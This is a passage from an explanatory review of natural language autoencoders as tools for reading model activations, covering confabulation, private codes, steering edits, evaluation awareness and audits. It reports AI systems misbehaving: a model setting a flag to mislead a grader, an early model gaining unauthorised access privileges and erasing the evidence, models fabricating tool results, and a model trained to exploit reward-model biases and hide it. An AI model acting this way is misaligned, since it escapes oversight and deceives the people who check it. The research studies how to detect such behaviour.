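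Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that training makes the problem worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they used Anthropic's method to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. A judge model labelled each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported. As FVE rose, the explanations had a larger share of contradicted or unsupported claims and more writing defects. An index combining these two measures correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. For four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, the figure was 76% to 93%.

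It is unclear why Anthropic found a flat rate while Lek and colleagues found a rising one. The two studies used different subject models and judges. Lek and colleagues' measure is also strict, since a correct guess about how the text continues could count as unsupported.

The descriptions became more informative even as they became less accurate. To measure informativeness, Lek and colleagues had a judge model answer questions about a text using either that text's description or the description of a similar text with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" The correct description's advantage over the other, measured in log-probability, roughly doubled within the first few hundred training steps.

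A false detail can apparently carry useful information. One text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of the singer Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they still indicate that the text is about someone's real name, and the last two surnames share several letters with "Grizzell". A reconstructor might be able to use both clues.

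### Tests for a hidden code

If false wording can help the reconstructor, some of it may work as a code. Anthropic tested for this by paraphrasing and translating explanations, and found little evidence of a code. The rewording lowered FVE slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the descriptions coherent, and the other condensed the descriptions to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider this clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the drop in FVE from the coherence rewrite suggests that the reconstructor was using some false claims, although the rewrite may have removed true ones too.

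### Why a successful reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be false even if another model can rebuild the activation from it. They hold that reconstruction tests only whether the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether it is right about what the activation does. People often identify things with false descriptions. At a party, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right man even if his glass contains water.

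Šekrst and Geld compare NLA descriptions to chatbots' step-by-step reasoning and to people's accounts of their own motives, both of which can be fluent but differ from the process that produced the behaviour. They also object that the reconstruction test isn't independent of the explanation, because the reconstructor that checks the description was trained together with the verbalizer that wrote it. By contrast, when researchers change an activation and observe what the subject model does, the result doesn't depend on the explanation.

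In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) reports a retrieval test of a system much like an NLA, which he developed independently of Anthropic. He generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation, and compared the result with the originals. The closest original was the right one 95.7% of the time, and the right one was among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev says this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. If most of the 1,000 activations came from texts on different subjects, a rough theme and the last word might be enough to tell them apart.

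Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Let $AV$ be the verbalizer, $AR$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ a rule that replaces every text with another in a way that can be undone. Now rewrite every description with $\sigma$ and have the reconstructor undo the change before it starts. For any activation $h$,

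$$AR\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(AV(h)))\big) = AR(AV(h)).$$

Swapping "Budapest" and "Vienna" throughout is one such rule. It changes the meaning of the descriptions but none of the reconstructions. The proof shows that such a swap is possible, but not that training produces one. In practice, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the verbalizer fairly close to ordinary English.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

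Zhang and Turner tested how much the truth of the descriptions matters for reconstruction. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, then another whose warm start used false descriptions. To get these descriptions, they told Claude to identify the features a language model would use to predict the next words, then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art form came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

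Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the two NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. In this table, such claims are simply called true:

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

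Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the NLA with the false warm start still made only about a tenth as many true claims as the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's claims became less accurate during the same training. These percentages are much lower than those for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, even though its FVE was lower (0.61). Zhang and Turner used a small, older subject model and only 20,000 documents, so the exact rates may not apply to larger systems.

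Zhang and Turner suggest that false descriptions work so well partly because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to write only false statements. The last paragraph of an NLA's description usually concerns that word. Earlier work found that removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly matters. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraphs of Claude's descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of a description could therefore be false without harming the reconstruction much.

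The other possible reason is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about crafts and medieval monks for texts about libraries, a reconstructor could learn to infer the real subject from the invented detail.

Reinforcement learning did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. In one experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In another experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. Only 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. The reward therefore discourages padding, which takes up space in a description of limited length, but not false statements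 that carry information.

### Claims that are false but useful to the reconstructor

A description can contain both false claims that help reconstruction and false claims that make no difference to it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, distinguishes them by changing one claim at a time. He calls a claim *grounded* if changing it to a false alternative, or to a different one if it is already false, makes the reconstruction noticeably worse. The reconstruction score is

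$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

where $\cos(\hat h, h)$ is the similarity between the rebuilt and the original activation, and the floor is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a description scores 0.84 with "the answer is the Danube" and 0.83 with "the answer is the Rhine". The drop is only 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.05 the claim about the Danube isn't grounded, even though it is true.

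Grounding and truth can occur in any combination. These are invented claims from a description of "Hungary" in the river prompt:

| | Changing the claim hurts reconstruction | Changing the claim makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| True | "A question about a river" | "The question is in English" |
| False | "The capital is Vienna", if the reconstructor treats "Vienna" as Budapest | "The question comes from an atlas of 1987" |

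Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had a high average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. These figures are lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive: in a control experiment, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed grounded claims at the same rate, the real share at the 0.05 threshold would be closer to 8%.

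Reconstruction seems to depend on the general meaning of the text. The score held up after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Simple classifiers also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. Many details in the descriptions may therefore have been absent from the activations.

False claims that the reconstruction depends on are harder to study in ordinary text, so Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace listings built from templates. Each template had slots for details such as names and objects, and he knew the correct value for every slot. In all five runs of standard NLA training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls *private codes*, false wording that the reconstructor used. For these slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by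 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a slot whose value came later in the text, so the activation could not have contained it.

To check that these were codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one never trained on the verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims would have lost their grounding too. The experiment shows that standard training can produce private codes, though they probably develop more easily in template texts with a handful of slots than in ordinary language.

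### Telling a true account from a close rival

According to Denamganaï, another audit, by Sood, added a sentence to the description to test whether the reconstruction depends on the description's content. Tests like this and Dingeto's measure what the reconstructor uses, while Denamganaï tested whether a reader of a description can tell what is true.

He took 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each, a language model wrote a short, true account of the conversation and then edited it into false rivals by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model ranked the accounts with the NLA's description or the transcript as evidence. Some accounts can be picked out without any evidence because of how they are written, so Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a floor. The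 result is a gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

If the judge scores 0.40 with the wrong evidence and 0.46 with the right evidence, the gain is 0.06/0.60, or 10%.

The judge's gain with the NLA's descriptions was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it was 92% to 100%, so the accounts were different enough to tell apart. The descriptions helped much more with working out which conversation an account was about, where the gains for Qwen were 58% to 74%. This matches Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying and describing. Other ways of reading the activations also produced much smaller gains than the transcript, at 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens.

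Denamganaï also ranked the accounts by how closely the activation reconstructed from each one matched the activation reconstructed from the description. For Qwen, a reconstructor from a different NLA did this at least as well as the one trained with the verbalizer, so a private code doesn't explain the results. Gemma's own reconstructor worked better on its verbalizer's descriptions than an outside one did, so that pair may have a partly private code. A simpler explanation for the poor results is that training never compares a description with similar but false accounts, so it doesn't teach the verbalizer to include the details that would rule them out.

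In all these tests, the transcript showed which account was true. Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused the model's answer. He determined this by rerunning the question without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could infer little about its influence. This is only one kind of fact, but reporting such facts would make an NLA more useful than the transcript.

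### What a good reconstruction does establish

A high FVE shows that the descriptions depend on the activations and contain much of the information needed to reconstruct them. If the FVE stays high after paraphrasing or with an independent reconstructor, that information is unlikely to be in a private code. A low FVE means that the descriptions leave out a lot or that the reconstructor can't use what they contain.

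But FVE is an average over many activations, so it is weak evidence about whether a particular claim is true. It is also a poor way to compare the accuracy of different NLAs. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs had almost the same FVE but very different rates of true claims, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA was more accurate than both despite having a lower FVE. Anyone relying on a specific claim should test that claim, starting with whether the input text supports it.

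### Changing the reward

One possible remedy is to change the verbalizer's reward. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes a reward for factual accuracy, and *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* suggests a small penalty for length. But Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text would bias descriptions away from what can be read from the activation alone. The verbalizer could get better at summarizing the text without telling investigators anything more about the model. When Dingeto rewarded grounding directly, the verbalizer's score rose because it merged and rearranged its sentences, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement.

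Lek and colleagues' remedy, *Flow-NLA*, is a different reconstruction task. Ordinary NLA training scores a single best guess at the activation, so it may give no credit for true but partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities but doesn't improve the best single guess. For example, given the description, a guess of (1, 0) has a squared error of 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, for an average of 2. Without the description, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

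Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to separate the activation from the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), the original could as easily have pointed up as right. "Left or right" now settles the matter, so the description earns a reward. In general, the noisy copy is

$$x_\lambda = a\,x + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1, \qquad \lambda = \log(a^2/b^2),$$

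where $x$ is the rescaled activation, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\lambda$ measures how much of the activation remains. The reward for a description $z$ adds up the errors in the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert^2 \, d\lambda.$$

The table compares the results with those of ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same subject models. Accuracy is the share of questions about the text that the judge answered correctly when it had only the description.

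| Subject model | Contradicted or unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA mainly kept false and unsupported claims from increasing during training. Their share stayed near or fell below its level after the warm start, and the descriptions had fewer writing defects. For Qwen and Apertus, though, the descriptions were two to four points worse for predicting whether the subject model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

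Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward measures how well a description helps to predict the activation, so a false but informative claim can still raise it. Lek and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, and they acknowledge that the training runs differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

### Training the subject model to be easier to read

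Dingeto proposes changing the subject model instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, is a form of *decodability supervision*. Researchers choose some content in advance, such as a list of words, and add simple linear classifiers that try to detect it from the subject model's activations. The subject model trains on both tasks at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}},$$

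where the first term is its usual loss for predicting text and $w$ sets the weight of the second. This rewards the model for keeping the chosen content in a form that a simple classifier can read. Afterwards, researchers can train new classifiers to check what a verbalizer writes.

In the template experiments, RECAP made the chosen content fully readable, and new NLAs described it correctly almost every time without using private codes. The subject model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

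The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, the loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share of words that the verbalizer correctly placed in the text rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The gap between grounded and true words shrank only from 0.42 to 0.33, so the reconstructor still used a lot of false wording.

The classifiers were more reliable than the descriptions. With RECAP, they ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without it. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would otherwise have caused. The classifiers still ranked true words above false ones 95.2% of the time with RECAP,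 but only 50.8% without it, which is about chance.

RECAP only helps with content chosen in advance. It did not improve the classifiers' performance on other words. It also requires further training of the subject model, and the benefit wears off within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless researchers continue the RECAP training. Content that is easy to read from the activations may also have little effect on the model's behaviour, which hardly changed when Dingeto replaced the activations containing that content.

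## Checking explanations with interventions and planted answers

Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the input text, but the text doesn't show whether a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" or suspects that it is in a test. Nobody can observe these things directly, but researchers can work out what else should be true if a description is right, and look for that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their NLAs by editing descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match, looking for the same account in other evidence, altering conditions that should alter the descriptions, and auditing a model whose hidden goal they already knew.

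### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

If a model plans its rhymes, changing the plan should change the rhyme. An NLA lets researchers try this by editing text, because the reconstructor can turn any description into an activation.

In the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of the line break after "grab it" mentioned rabbits repeatedly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. They ran the original description $z$ and the edited one $z'$ through the reconstructor and took the difference:

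$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z).$$

Subtracting removes whatever the two reconstructions have in common, including errors that occur in both. The researchers then added this direction to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

This is the rescaling that activation oracles use, with $\alpha$ added to set the size of the change relative to the activation.

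At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the overall success rate at only about half, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. An edit can therefore fail because the plan matters at a different layer, even if the description is right.

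Even the successful edits have a simpler explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it was planning anything.

Another experiment avoids this problem. It was prompted by a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then defined the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. To study reasoning about rewards in a simpler setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but put a short formula rewarding even numbers in the system prompt. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was present it almost always gave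 an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

The descriptions did mention it, especially at the last character of the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that character, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that position only. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

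This is a stronger test because the words in the edit don't name the new behaviour. A vector that merely promoted those words would make the model write about penalties. To change the model's answer from 42 to an odd number, the vector had to affect something the model used to choose it, and according to the description, the model used the reward information in this way.

The evidence is still limited. The model's preference for even numbers changed with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently doesn't replicate on Anthropic's public API. A random vector is also a weak control, because a "penalty" vector might make the model more cautious in general, and a more cautious model might simply do what the user asked. Researchers could test this by editing the description to mention a penalty for something irrelevant, such as long answers. As with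 steering on a labelled feature, a successful edit supports only the claim that the researchers edited. For example, the rabbit description also quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt, and the mouse experiment provides no evidence for that quotation.

### Looking for the same account in other evidence

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, they gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It might have been deceiving the user about the tool or relying on its own calculation.

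The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that number when it answered. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

In an attribution graph for the answer, features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the early calculation had more influence.

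The graph is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer. If the verbalizer had made up the early calculation, we would have no reason to expect "ends in 91" features on the problem. But the graph supports only the account of where the number came from. The conclusion that the model wasn't planning to deceive anyone still depends on the NLA, particularly on the fact that its explanations at the earlier tokens don't mention deception. That is fairly weak evidence, since an NLA can miss things.

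Changing the prompt can also provide evidence for an explanation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message in which the most obvious cue was the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model seemed to keep representing the user as a Russian speaker writing in English.

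This suggested an unusual fault in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the replies in the original language, a model would learn to look for subtle signs of the user's "real" language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data that matched this description.

The find is impressive because the hypothesis predicted a specific fault in data that the NLA's descriptions didn't quote. It supports the general theme of the descriptions, that the model was inferring the user's native language, but not each statement in them. It also doesn't prove that the faulty data caused the behaviour. Proving that would require training a model without the data. A researcher might have suspected mismatched data from the replies alone, but the descriptions made that suspicion more specific by showing how early the model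 represented Russian.

### Changing what the model should suspect

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing it down.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned being tested. An NLA description from the same transcript read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

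Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions were more common when the model had more reason to suspect a test. For each transcript, they had the NLA describe 50 random tokens of the model's response. A language model graded each description, and they counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

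| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on the share of aware transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared evaluations with real use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on internal coding sessions |
| Steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness | Up or down to match | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrote prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

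On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports some of the individual shares: 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in conversations from the Claude website. The share for internal coding sessions was 4%, or two transcripts out of 50, and in both of them people were designing evaluations.

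One objection to the comparison with real use is that the verbalizer could recognise a benchmark by its wording, if the activation retains enough of the text, even when the subject model had processed it as an ordinary task. Some descriptions of SWE-bench transcripts did name the benchmark. The realistic rewrites don't fully answer this objection because they also change the text. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from a chemist who wants help with a sample, which anyone would find harder to recognise as a test.

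Steering is different because the prompts stay the same. The researchers built the steering vectors by comparing activations on two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. Adding these vectors increased the share of aware transcripts, even on benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test, and subtracting them reduced it. So the descriptions respond to something in the activations. But the verbalizer may have been reporting the added vector rather than detecting a suspicion that the model formed by itself.

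Together, the experiments make it unlikely that the verbalizer was mentioning tests at random. They support using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, but not reading 26% as the probability that the model believes it is in a test, or as the share of problems on which it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no evidence that the measure is calibrated, and they call the rule of flagging any one of 50 descriptions arbitrary.

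A short calculation illustrates how much this rule matters. If each description has a probability $p$ of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 5%, and with $p$ at 0.5% it is 22%. Reading 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the 5% to 18% without any change in the model.

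The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model has no suspicions.

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. But the model might put the clues together only when asked, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs for these reasons, though they acknowledge that simple classifiers trained on activations might work too.

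### Auditing a model with a planted goal

All of these checks leave some doubt about what the model represented. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by training a hidden goal into a model and then testing whether an investigator can find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

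The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA or an SAE, or search the training data. An audit succeeded only if the report established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. A report that only listed odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, did not count as a success.

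| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12% to 15% of audits, compared with less than 3% without it | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only, including the documents about the paper | No benefit | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Won more often | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA over the response. Some descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA helped the auditor connect an odd habit it had already found to its cause, but didn't help the auditor find more of these habits.

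With the pretraining data, the auditor hardly needed an NLA, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Access to all the training data made the auditor less successful. It seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training, so it mostly searched there.

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, partly because of how the researchers trained it. In earlier experiments, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA only on general text, which is closer to a real audit, where nobody knows which documents matter. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some information from the paper, whereas the SAE had to learn everything from the activations.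 The result is good evidence that an NLA is more useful in this situation, but not that it reads activations more accurately than an SAE.

Two other choices may have favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules gave it too little weight. They also used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Someone investigating an unknown model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

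The planted goal was also unusually easy to describe, because the model had been trained on a paper that named and described it. A goal picked up gradually in ordinary training might have no name. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and advises caution in interpreting it. Even in this exercise, auditors who had the NLA but no access to the training data failed at least 85% of the time.

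### Training for more useful descriptions

A single planted goal can't show which kinds of information an NLA reports well. Bazzani and Mossing built a set of smaller tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, and used them to compare different ways of training an NLA. Besides the tests of whether descriptions reveal an author's age or native language, they included two that resemble an investigator's work:

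- **Hint influence.** Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If it gives a wrong answer, the researchers ask again without the square. The square influenced Qwen if it now answers correctly, and didn't if it gives the same wrong answer. A judge model has to tell the two cases apart from the NLA's descriptions.
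- **Fabrication.** Qwen has to look up a fact or check a status, but the necessary tool is broken. In some cases, it makes up the result and doesn't admit it. The judge looks for signs in the descriptions that Qwen represented the result as invented, such as "mock license records".

The judge flagged a fabrication in only about 1% of transcripts that had none. But scores on the fabrication test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare NLAs.

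The improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers at the chosen position, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the activation at layer 24. One reason for the added inputs is that some information is easier to find outside that activation. For six models with a secret word from the game Taboo, an ordinary NLA trained on layer 24 named the word more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer.

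The change aimed at false claims comes in a short final phase, 50 training steps after the usual 500. Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the text and with four possible continuations, and gives it a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The verbalizer's reward becomes

$$R = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4},$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.0213. A score of 9 therefore adds 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 1 subtracts the same amount, and a score of 5 changes nothing. Bazzani and Mossing chose this value so that accuracy would account for about half the variation in the reward.

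The descriptions contained substantially fewer false claims about the text. The other test results didn't get noticeably worse, except that the NLA became less likely to name a concept the researchers had steered Qwen with.

The timing of the accuracy reward matters a great deal. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy from the start, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. One text was about a Korean language event at Cornell University. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with the accuracy reward gave the true but much less specific description "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

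The reward also doesn't cover the claims that investigators care about most. The judge is instructed not to reward or penalize claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. An NLA could therefore become much more accurate about the text while its claims about the model's thinking stayed as unreliable as before. Readers might even trust those claims more because the surrounding sentences were correct.

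Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Averaged over 12 training runs, every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got better at naming secret words and injected concepts but no better at detecting the influence of hints or a blogger's age. Even though their reconstructions were still improving, they got worse at identifying the period of an old book and at describing how Qwen might have solved a maths problem it had to answer immediately, for example by "using Vieta's formula".

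Bazzani and Mossing suggest that as training continues, details that help reconstruction may replace details that would help an investigator. Copying the text is an extreme case, because it may help the reconstructor but an investigator already has the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA the activations from 12 consecutive positions, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

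The decline on maths problems is harder to interpret than the decline on old books, because the books have known dates to check against. Nobody knows how Qwen got its answer to a maths problem, so the judge decides only whether a technique is plausible for that problem. A verbalizer could pass by recognising the type of problem and naming a standard method. Still, the results are a good reason to decide when to stop training by testing for the information an investigator needs, rather than by FVE alone.

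### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic already uses NLAs to examine models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain access privileges it shouldn't have had, then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In these audits, Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and they try to confirm a finding by other methods before fully trusting it.

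A monitor that watches a model at work has less opportunity to check explanations than an investigator, who can spend days on one transcript, because the monitor has to get through many. Describing even one long transcript in full with NLAs takes too much compute. For the same reason, Anthropic considers them unsuitable for large-scale monitoring of training runs.

A monitor can use less compute by averaging the activations over a window of text and describing only the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that the best width depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Descriptions mentioned a Taboo model's secret word mostly at the start of the model's turn, so wider windows diluted the signal and made the word harder to find. Signs of fabrication appeared throughout an invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it. A monitor with wide windows would be better at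 catching a sustained falsehood than a thought that appears at a single token.

The demand for such monitors is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey points out that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has reported a decline in monitorability, finding GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the same December 2026 update, he argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. According to *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), an analysis of the update on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), Anthropic considers its activation monitoring methods too unreliable to be the main defence, but already useful for catching problems that a model's written output doesn't reveal.

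## Assistants and agents that run the tools and report the findings

Labellers and verbalizers describe a result that someone else chose to produce, but an assistant or agent also chooses and runs the tools. A mistake in choosing a tool, running it or interpreting its output can make the answer wrong even if the tool works correctly.

### Chat assistants

Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, present a chat assistant for people who want to examine a language model without writing code. Suppose a user uploads a model and asks how it attends to other tokens when it processes the word "she". The assistant answers in four steps:

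1. **Rewriting.** An orchestrator, Google's Gemma 3 27B, rewrites the request and fills in what is missing. The user gave no example, so it makes one up: "Maria went to the library because she needed a book."
2. **Routing.** A small model turns the request into a vector and compares it with vectors for the descriptions of four tools. The closest match here is TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting layers and attention heads.
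3. **Running the tool.** TransformerLens calculates how much each position draws on every other position, and returns an interactive picture.
4. **Wording.** The orchestrator explains the picture in ordinary language.

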